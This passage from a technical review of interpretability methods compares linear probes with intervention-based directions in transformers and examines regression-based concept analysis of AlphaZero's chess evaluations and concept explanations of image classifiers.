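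As λ grows very large, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances, so they change from a filter into what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern. In that limit, a high-variance direction gets zero weight if it doesn't covary with the variable. Haufe and colleagues warn that penalties do not make a probe's weights interpretable. This is consistent with the formula, because the weights match the pattern only in the limit, where the probe may predict poorly.

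### Three ways to find a direction

Emneby and colleagues compared least-squares and ridge probes with distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues that uses interventions instead of decoding. The search starts from a random direction, intervenes along it, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the direction to reduce the error. For the Markov network, it learns a plane, because three probabilities that add to 1 can vary in only two independent ways.

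The interventions differed between the two networks. In the Markov network, the researchers chose a target belief state, made the smallest edit that brought the probe's reading to that target, and compared the network's predictions with the ones that the target implies. They used 496 targets spread evenly over the triangle and three starting points near its corners. In Llama-2-7B, they took two people and replaced one person's coordinate along the direction v with the other's:

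Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base)·v

The model's expected decade should then move to the source person's decade. In both cases, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the actual output and the correct one. For ridge regression, the penalty was chosen from a range of values to give the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Method | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
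|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Markov | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Markov | Alignment search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

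In the Markov network, the least-squares probe decodes the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but editing along the least-squares directions has practically no effect. The ridge probe's intervention loss is about 110 times lower. In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's intervention loss is 13.7, which equals the loss without intervention.

Because the birth years have a variance of 1, the decoding losses for Llama-2-7B convert directly to R² values of 0.93 for least squares, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for alignment search. Alignment search finds the direction that controls the answer best, but that direction is the worst of the three for predicting the birth year. Its control is also far from complete, since the expected decade is still off by about 2.5 decades (the square root of 6.42), compared with 3.7 without any intervention.

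The weights are distributed as the formula predicts. In the Markov network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not explain why such a low-variance direction covaries with the beliefs. In Llama-2-7B, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions, as expected if most of them were unrelated to birth year.

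Directions that have no effect separately might still have one in combination, so the researchers restricted alignment search to the 100 directions with the most least-squares weight in Llama-2-7B, and to the top seven in the Markov network. Neither search found anything that changed the output. The seven directions held over 99.9% of the squared weight in the Markov network, but the 100 held only about 35% in Llama-2-7B, so the check is less complete for Llama-2-7B.

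Alignment search is bound to do well on intervention loss, since it minimises exactly that. Ridge's closeness to alignment search is more informative, because the researchers fitted each ridge probe to the birth years or beliefs alone and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen penalties. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so the 26° between the ridge and alignment search directions is very small. High variance doesn't explain the match either, since the chosen ridge probe puts little weight on the highest-variance direction in Llama-2-7B, which has a variance of 25,570.

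### Held-out data catch one failure and miss the other

Testing on held-out prompts would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares probe's decoding loss rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 prompts, least squares had fitted a lot of noise.

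For the Markov network, choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy would select the wrong probe. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe had a loss of 0.00043, against 0.0049 for ridge, but editing along the least-squares directions still did nothing. The quiet directions covary with the beliefs in new sequences too, so the covariance isn't a sampling accident, but the network doesn't use it.

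Shai and colleagues' cross-validation could not have detected this problem. Their finding that the network represents the beliefs still stands, and the interventions strengthen it. The ridge probe also recovers the triangle, with some distortion, and edits along its plane change the predictions roughly as they should. But the weights of an unpenalised regression do not show where in the activations those beliefs are.

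Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention loss, but they note that ridge carries no guarantee. The formula explains why least squares is likely to go wrong, but it doesn't show that ridge finds the directions a network uses, or that those directions have high variance. Networks use some low-variance features, and a penalty would suppress these too. The theory covers numerical variables, whereas most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. The experiments include only one language model. Except in the held-out comparison, the researchers scored everything on the same data they used for fitting, which may make ridge and alignment search look somewhat better than they are.

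### Reading and steering in other models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a similar idea on yes-or-no concepts in three more language models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each concept, they took the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples, which corresponds to the pattern, and adjusted it for the variation within each class. The adjustment depends on a setting λ that works like the ridge penalty. A small λ gives a filter, and a very large λ gives the plain difference.

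The concepts were truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept had a smaller λ than the best one for steering (adding the direction to the activations to change the output). The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the plain difference. To compare steering fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose strengths at which every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

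For truthfulness, the best probe then had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the plain difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Most of that gain disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. So a good probe with a moderate penalty can still have an effect, but its accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it will steer.

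More generally, no fit to observed activations can settle the matter. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify*, consider a direction along which the activations never vary in the data. Changing how the later layers respond to movement in that direction does not alter the output for any observed input. Every correlation and every probe also stays the same, but an edit in that direction can now have any effect.

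They measured the practical consequences for features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. When they switched off single features in three families of models, a linear probe correctly predicted the sign of the resulting change in only 17% to 35% of the cases with an effect. Predictions from the model's own derivatives were right in 91% to 97% of them. One reason for the low score is that the probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens.

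### Readable beliefs that later layers bypass

Removing the low-variance directions doesn't guarantee success either. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models and looked in their activations for an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state. Their probe applied ridge regression to only the highest-variance principal components, eight in the main experiments.

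In Qwen-3-1.7B, interventions along the probe's directions in later layers moved the predictions towards the intended belief. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probe also had a high R² in the first three layers, where interventions failed. Even replacing the whole activation vector with one from another sequence did not shift the prediction to that sequence's belief. No choice of penalty could have made the probe's interventions work there, because the later layers did not rely on that vector for the belief. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, the beliefs were also easy to read, and replacing the whole vector again failed.

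The comparison also helped rule out simpler explanations. A prediction based only on the latest symbol was easy to read from Qwen's activations whether or not the longer history mattered. Editing that prediction worked nearly as well as editing the belief when the longer history didn't matter, and had essentially no effect when it did.

Even when a belief drives a network's output, the network may not have computed it by step-by-step updating. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process and found that it attended mostly to a few recent symbols. They fitted a probe for the last eight symbols and combined it with the best linear rule for predicting the next symbol. The resulting weights nearly equalled those of the network's output layer. This match is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a good fit is, and it suggests that the network predicts from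 a short window of symbols instead of updating a belief with each new one.

### Beliefs in an untrained network

If recent symbols are enough to estimate the belief, a probe may succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Abdullah X tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) with two-layer transformers and a four-state process, varying how clearly the visible symbols reveal the hidden state. A ridge probe recovered the beliefs with a high R² in every version, but it did about as well on an untrained copy of the network. A regression on the last four symbols, with no network, did as well or better.

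He then grouped the trained network's activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. To force a state, he replaced an activation vector with the average of that state's cluster. He then measured how far the output was from the correct prediction for that state. Both errors in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences, so lower is better.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Belief R², trained | Belief error, trained | Belief error, untrained | Output error, no edit | Output error, right cluster | Output error, wrong cluster |
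|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, the right cluster roughly halved the output error and the wrong one increased it. In the hard version, the wrong cluster helped as much as the right one, so the edit no longer carried information about a particular state. R² was still 0.777 in the hard version, so it could not be used to detect this failure.

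Swapping in real activations from other sequences, instead of artificial averages, gave similar results. Swaps between clusters changed the output more than swaps within a cluster, by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and only 0.002 in the hard one. In the easy version, the clusters also reproduced the process's rules for moving between states, but the untrained network's clusters did so almost as well. Training clearly improved this match only in the medium version.

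### Beliefs in natural-looking text

These processes all produce artificial strings of symbols, but Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a Markov process in ordinary prose. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text, he steered it at every token along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. The eight states formed a ring, and at each token the process stayed where it was with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

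A ridge probe predicted the ideal observer's beliefs from this network with an R² of 0.49 on held-out documents. The state the probe rated most probable was correct for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, who knows exactly how the steering affects the text. The R² was low for a network trained on unsteered text.

The more informative control was a network trained on text in which the same eight states could change to any other state, not only to a neighbour. It still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the original documents. Most of the fit therefore requires only recognising the current state from the text, and at most the remaining 0.08 reflects what the original network learned about the ring. The two networks scored the same before the first change of state in a document, when information about the ring gives no advantage.

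Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change. A circular arrangement explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle. In the control networks, the true order did not stand out. He ran no interventions, so it is unclear whether the network uses either the circular arrangement or the beliefs.

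For ordinary language models, there are no known hidden states to regress on. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few states would. In five of the 13 candidates found, position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also had the highest steering score, 0.419, though one of the random groups reached 0.358.

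## Chess concepts and the problem of correlated variables

A chess player who is a rook ahead usually also has more moves to choose from. A regression that uses both facts to predict a network's rating of the position must give each a weight, and the data may not be enough to determine those weights. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted regressions of this kind to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

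AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which gives each move a probability and each position a value v. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

### Piece values

Their surrogate for the value is

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where c lists the concepts' values in a position, w holds their weights and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and AlphaZero's network applies it as the last step in calculating v. Up to that step, the surrogate is an ordinary weighted sum.

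In the first version, the concepts were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and set 30,000 aside for testing. For the piece counts, they kept only positions where the players differed in at least one count. They minimised the average absolute error, because minimising the squared error made the piece weights systematically too small. They repeated the fit for copies of the network saved over a million training steps. Measured in pawns, the weights settled close to the textbook values after 128,000 steps.

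The method came from *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), which fitted the same formula to the results of AlphaZero's games instead of to its value output. The resulting weights for standard chess were also close to the textbook values. The paper then refitted the weights under changed rules. When pawns could also move sideways, the other pieces were worth fewer pawns, as one would expect if pawns had become more useful.

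Other ways of measuring a piece's value give different results. *PAWN* (2026) defines it by ablation, as the change in the evaluation by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, when the piece is removed.

| Source | What the values describe | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Convention | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Game results, standard rules | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
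| Tomašev and colleagues | Game results, sideways pawns | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| *PAWN* | Change in Stockfish's evaluation | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The low values for the rook and queen may come from the scale. Recent versions of Stockfish tie the evaluation to the chances of winning, drawing and losing, and further losses change those chances less once a player has already lost a knight. The tanh has the same effect. Suppose a pawn adds 0.2 inside the tanh and a queen adds 1.8, nine times as much. From an equal position, losing the pawn lowers the output by 0.20 and losing the queen lowers it by 0.95, less than five times as much.

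### When each concept gained weight

McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six scores from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8:

- Material adds up preset values for the pieces, which depend on the phase of the game.
- Imbalance compares the two sides' piece counts and rewards, for example, a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight.
- Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack.
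- King safety depends on the attackers near the king and the pawns that shelter it, among other things.
- Threats covers dangers to pieces, such as leaving them undefended.
- Space counts safe squares in the centre.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation made the weights comparable. Material gained weight first, at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Space gained weight late and stayed low, while imbalance had a small negative weight.

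The journal version, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) under the same title, gives a different order. The weights for material and space were the first to differ significantly from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000. Imbalance briefly had a tiny weight. Space's place in this order may depend partly on the criterion, since a weight can differ reliably from zero long before it is large enough to matter.

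Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, studied games between saved copies of AlphaZero before he saw any of these results. He found that the 16,000-step copy had only a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step copy. The 32,000-step copy's main weakness against the 64,000-step copy was king safety. His account supports the broad order of material first and king safety later.

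The 2022 version also gives 95% confidence intervals for the weights, computed from three training runs with three samples each. The intervals show how much the weights vary between runs, but not how much of the value output the six concepts explain or what a weight means when concepts overlap.

### Probes of the inner layers

The value regression uses only the board and the final output, so it cannot show whether any layer represents mobility or king safety. To test that, McGrath and colleagues trained separate probes, each of which predicts a concept from the 16,384 activations of one layer. A penalty pushed most of each probe's weights to zero. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's total score with an R² above 0.75 on held-out positions. For comparison, the researchers fitted probes to the raw board, to an untrained network and to random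 labels.

In all 12 extreme errors where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore unfinished exchanges because the engine's search plays them out, while AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little.

Probes could predict imbalance from early layers but not from the last one. McGrath and colleagues consider this consistent with imbalance's near-zero weight in the value regression. The agreement is weak evidence, because probe accuracy for threats and material also drops in the later layers, yet both have clear weights in the regression.

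### Two correlated concepts

A simpler possible reason for the near-zero weight is that imbalance adds little once material is in the regression, since Stockfish computes both from piece counts. The version with piece counts alone omits mobility, so the queen's weight includes any value that comes from the mobility a queen usually brings.

A small example shows how large these effects can be. Let x₁ be material and x₂ mobility, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Leaving out the tanh, suppose that a network computes

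y = 2x₁ + x₂

A regression on both concepts recovers the weights 2 and 1. If the researcher leaves out material, mobility's weight rises to 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and R² is still 0.82. Even if the network didn't use mobility and computed y = 2x₁, a regression on mobility alone would give mobility a weight of 1.6 and an R² of 0.64. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. As with ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, testing on held-out data doesn't reveal it.

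Including both concepts corrects the weights but does not settle how much of the variance each one explains. The variance of y is 2² + 1² + 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the last term, 3.2, comes from the two concepts jointly. The common rules for dividing the total give very different results:

| Rule | Material | Mobility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of each concept alone | 96% | 82% | 178% |
| Gain in R² when the concept is added last | 18% | 4% | 22% |
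| Average gain over both orders (Shapley value) | 57% | 43% | 100% |
| Strongest concept first, then the gain from the other | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| Squared weight times the concept's variance | 49% | 12% | 61% |

In this example, the second rule assigns 78% of the variance to neither concept, because either could explain it. Shen and colleagues used this rule for speech models when they dropped one group of variables at a time.

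More data cannot settle which rule to use, because the rules measure different things, but it does reduce the noise that correlation adds to the weights. With two variables, a correlation of r multiplies the sampling variance of each weight by 1/(1 − r²), which is 2.8 for r = 0.8 and about 50 for r = 0.99.

Experiments cannot always separate the concepts either. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so an experimenter can't change one of these facts without changing the other.

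### Giving shared variance to the strongest concept

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, chose the strongest-first rule. Their aim was to find out whether medical image classifiers rely on irrelevant concepts, such as a patient's sex or a mark on a photograph. (The next section covers other concept explanations of image classifiers.) Their method, ICON, predicts a layer's activations from the concepts:

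1. Put all the activations and concepts on the same scale, and include the outcome that the network predicts as an additional concept.
2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that have the largest covariance. Subtract what they account for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts the sum of activations, and credit each concept only with the extra variance it explains.
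4. Add up each concept's credit as a share of the layer's variance, and report the rest as unexplained.

In the chess example, ICON would give material 96% and mobility 4%. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention that suits screening, because it reduces false alarms. However, it can give almost no credit to a concept the network uses. If both weights in the example were 1, the concepts would be ranked by chance, and the first would get 90% of the credit.

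To test ICON against known answers, the researchers used ToyBrains, a program that generates simple images from causes the user chooses. Only 15 of their 100 concepts affected the images. The other 85 could not influence networks that received only images, but 60 of them were correlated with concepts that affected the images. The researchers trained 90 networks and calculated the share of each layer's variance that each concept caused. They compared these shares with each method's estimates from 500 images and 30 concepts. An error of 0 means that all the estimated shares are correct, and an error of 1 means complete disagreement.

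| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (R² of each concept alone) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (gain when added last) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (gain when added last) |

When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance scores of the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

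ICON's lead depends partly on the small sample. With about 5,000 images, the added-last rule was as accurate as ICON in the second-to-last layer. The simulation also favors the strongest-first rule, because the concepts that affect the images are independent of one another. When one of them shares variance with an irrelevant concept, the relevant concept should get all the credit for that variance. The test doesn't cover networks that use two correlated concepts, as in the chess example.

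Rane and colleagues also trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a particular microscope artefact, then analysed it on photographs where the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance, while probes gave it up to 12%. For classifiers trained on photographs with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma cases, the share ICON gave it at the output rose to 43%.

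In two studies of brain scans, the true answer was unknown. One network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed the largest share of the network's output to sex. After the researchers retrained it on data where sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. The other network predicted a person's age. ICON attributed 77% of that network's output to true age and left 22% unexplained. Probes ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test controlling for age and the other leading concepts found no significant link between employment status and the prediction.

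### Parents and children in a tree

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) studied a case where every relevant variable is known. They trained a small transformer on artificial sentences. Each sentence starts as one symbol, and in each of five rounds, fixed rules replace every symbol with a pair, giving 32 symbols at the end. These and the hidden symbols from earlier rounds form a family tree of 63 variables, in which each pair of children determines its parent.

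The researchers regressed the activations on all 63 variables together. They measured the strength of each variable by the variance of its own term, which corresponds to the last rule in the chess table. In a joint regression, a variable's weight depends only on the part of it that the other variables can't predict. This result is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, and the chess example illustrates it:

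1. Material predicts mobility as 0.8x₁, so the part left over is x₂ − 0.8x₁.
2. The variance of this remainder is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.
3. Its covariance with y is also 0.36.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a weight of 1, as before.

If an activation vector encodes only the first symbol of a sentence, a probe can still partly recover the symbol's parent, because the two are correlated. But in the joint regression, the parent's weights are exactly zero. In the trained transformer, such correlations gave probes for a parent an R² of 0.11 to 0.23 wherever the activations encoded its children.

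High probe scores can also be misleading. In the third layer, probes could almost perfectly read a variable that governs eight symbols, even though that variable explained about 10% of the variance or less.

In the joint regression for the first layer, the parent of each pair of symbols explained 89% to 99% of the variance at the end of the pair. In the fourth layer, the sum of all 63 terms did not explain 30% to 50% of the variance at most positions, so much of that layer depends on combinations of variables. Shared variance also remained a problem. At the 16th position in that layer, the individual strengths added up to 78%, but the terms together explained only 72%.

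The joint regression avoids omitted-variable bias here because the list of variables is complete, but nobody has a complete list for chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* presents evidence that AlphaZero represents concepts absent from human play, some of which the researchers taught to four grandmasters. A regression on human concepts alone would attribute any effect of these other concepts to the human concepts that correlate with them.

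### Matching the network and predicting the outcome

Even with a complete list of variables, a surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes it better than a linear model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures the match with a linearity score, which is the R² of the best linear surrogate for the network's output. For each dataset, he fitted a linear baseline to the real outcomes, trained a network on the same outcomes, and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the results were:

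| Score | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity score | How much of the network's output can a weighted sum reproduce? | 0.92 |
| R² of the baseline | How well does a weighted sum fitted to real costs predict them? | 0.78 |
| R² of the network | How well does the network predict real costs? | 0.87 |
| R² of the surrogate | How well does the linear copy of the network predict real costs? | 0.67 |

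The surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's output but none of the network's advantage over the baseline. The surrogate is a weighted sum, and the baseline is already the weighted sum that best predicts costs, so the surrogate cannot outperform it.

The surrogate's large shortfall against the baseline is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored every model on the same data with exact least squares, the gap of 0.11 would equal the part of the network's error that a weighted sum of the inputs can predict. Adding that sum to the network's output would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training usually removes errors that are this easy to correct, so the gap probably also reflects a small sample or details of the fitting.

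Tomašev and colleagues used regression to fit chess piece values to game results, which corresponds to Eshbaugh's baseline. McGrath and colleagues fitted the values to the network instead, which corresponds to his surrogate. Both sets of values were close to the textbook ones, but neither regression can explain why AlphaZero evaluates positions better than someone who only counts pieces.

The linearity score does fall when a network's output is strongly nonlinear. Eshbaugh trained a network on a noisy curve, y = x·sin(x). The network reached an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01, and neither linear model could predict the curve.

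He also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the poorest and richest 10% as well. The last two columns give the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error), so lower is better.

| Test data | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
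| Lowest incomes | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest incomes | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network equally well on middle and high incomes. It predicted prices much worse than the network on middle incomes but better on high incomes, where the network's error had nearly doubled.

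## Concept explanations of image classifiers

The chess regressions used concepts that people had already named and could score. Photographs rarely come with concept labels, so unsupervised concept methods search for concepts in the classifier's activations. An explanation of the prediction "dog" might highlight the parts of the picture that show ears or fur, and rate the importance of each concept.

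Most image classifiers end with a weighted sum. If h is the last representation, the score for class i, called its logit, is

yᵢ = fᵢ·h + bᵢ

where fᵢ contains the weights for that class and bᵢ is a constant. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Concept methods usually work on h. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes them as two steps: extract the concepts as directions in the space of activations, then score how much each one matters to the class.

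Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method of this kind called ICE. It takes many images of one class and collects the activations at every position in them in a table V, which it splits as

V = SP + U

Each row of P is a concept's direction, S records how strongly each concept appears at each position, and U is the remainder. S and P contain no negative numbers, so concepts can only add to one another. Because the last layer is linear, a concept's importance is the dot product of its direction with fᵢ, and the logit exactly equals the concepts' contributions plus the contribution of U and the constant.

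The user sees the concepts but not U. To find out how much the concepts explain, a researcher has to recombine them into an output, using a rule called the surrogate, and compare that output with the model's.

### Three ways to recombine concepts

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) compares three surrogates. Here vₖ is the direction of concept k, pₖ is the concept's score for an image, and αₖ is the importance the explanation assigns to it.

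- ICE's surrogate rebuilds the representation as the sum of pₖvₖ and passes it to the model's last layer.
- ConceptSHAP's surrogate trains a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to rebuild the representation from the scores, and then also uses the model's last layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to measure whether a set of concepts contains enough information for the prediction.
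- SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own surrogate, adds up αₖpₖ to get the logit. It has no trained parameters.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate represents the mental arithmetic a person needs to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that step requires a trained network, the explanation hasn't made the prediction easier to follow.

ICE's surrogate is SURF with the importances replaced by the model's own weights. Apart from the constant, its logit is fᵢ·(Σ pₖvₖ), which equals Σ pₖ(fᵢ·vₖ). Because the surrogate doesn't use the importances stated in an explanation, ICE's test cannot detect when they are wrong.

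A surrogate with trained weights can match a model even when its concepts are meaningless. Suppose that h has two entries, a and b, and that the model computes a − b. Pick two meaningless "concepts" with the scores p₁ = a + 2b and p₂ = 3a + b. A regression on these scores will find that 0.6p₂ − 0.8p₁ = a − b, which matches the model exactly. The match is credited to the concepts, although the trained weights produced it by undoing the arbitrary mixing. This surrogate is linear, so keeping a surrogate simple does not by itself prevent the problem. SURF avoids it by requiring the weights to come from the explanation.

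### Scoring random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja checked the surrogates on a ResNet-50 classifier trained to recognise the 101 object classes in the Caltech-101 dataset. They began with a perfect explanation, which gives each class one concept with the direction and length of fᵢ. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. A sound measure should show a worse match after each change.

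They scored each surrogate on all classes in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the surrogate's logits and the model's. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Both are useful because softmax makes errors among unlikely classes hard to detect, while the logit average gives the predicted class little weight.

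| Explanation | Surrogate | Same top class | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ICE | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| All random | ICE | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
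| All random | ConceptSHAP | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |
| All random | SURF | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

Only SURF behaves as it should. With random directions, ConceptSHAP's surrogate still matches the model's top class 97.6% of the time, although its logits are far off. Agreement on the top class is a poor measure by itself, since with random importances SURF's agreement also stays high, at 97.5%, while the probability error is almost as bad as for a random explanation.

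The 9% for ConceptSHAP's surrogate on the perfect explanation is less informative. A two-layer network of this size could almost certainly represent the exact answer, so its training probably caused the failure. The test also gave the network one concept score at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues gave it all the scores together. SURF scores perfectly by construction, because with this explanation it is the model's last layer.

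### Deleting concepts

Many concept methods use a deletion test instead of a surrogate. The researcher removes concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and measures how much the output drops. A steep drop counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful. Some methods remove a concept by painting over the relevant pixels. *CRAFT* (2022) instead sets the concept's score to zero, rebuilds the representation and measures the change in the logit.

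Painting over pixels creates images unlike any in the training data, and the classifier may react to this difference instead of the missing concept. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images. The work behind ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class, and ROAD fills in the area instead of retraining. The choice of filler also matters, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) recommends one that leads the model to give nearly equal logits to every class when it covers the whole image.

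Kumar and Ahuja extend the objection to deletions inside the network. It has less force at the last layer, where the model is linear and removing a concept changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. But deletion is a weak test even there. Suppose a logit of 10 consists of 2 from ears, 1 from fur and 7 from a remainder that the user never sees. Deleting ears lowers the logit by 2 and deleting fur lowers it by 1, so an explanation that ranks ears above fur passes the test, even though the two concepts account for only 3 of the 10.

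### How seven methods rank

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven methods, with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, they included CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition, and sparse autoencoders. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD, a later version, finds concepts in image segments. The last column is for a different network, which predicts face attributes in the CelebA dataset.

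| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Logit error, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 3.16 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | – |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.83 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 5.55 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 6.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 7.75 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 6.77 |

The random explanation of the same ResNet-50 had a logit error of 3.17, and four of the seven methods had larger errors. Sparse autoencoders also had the lowest errors on two other object classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, though their probability error on VGG11 was still 0.567. On a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

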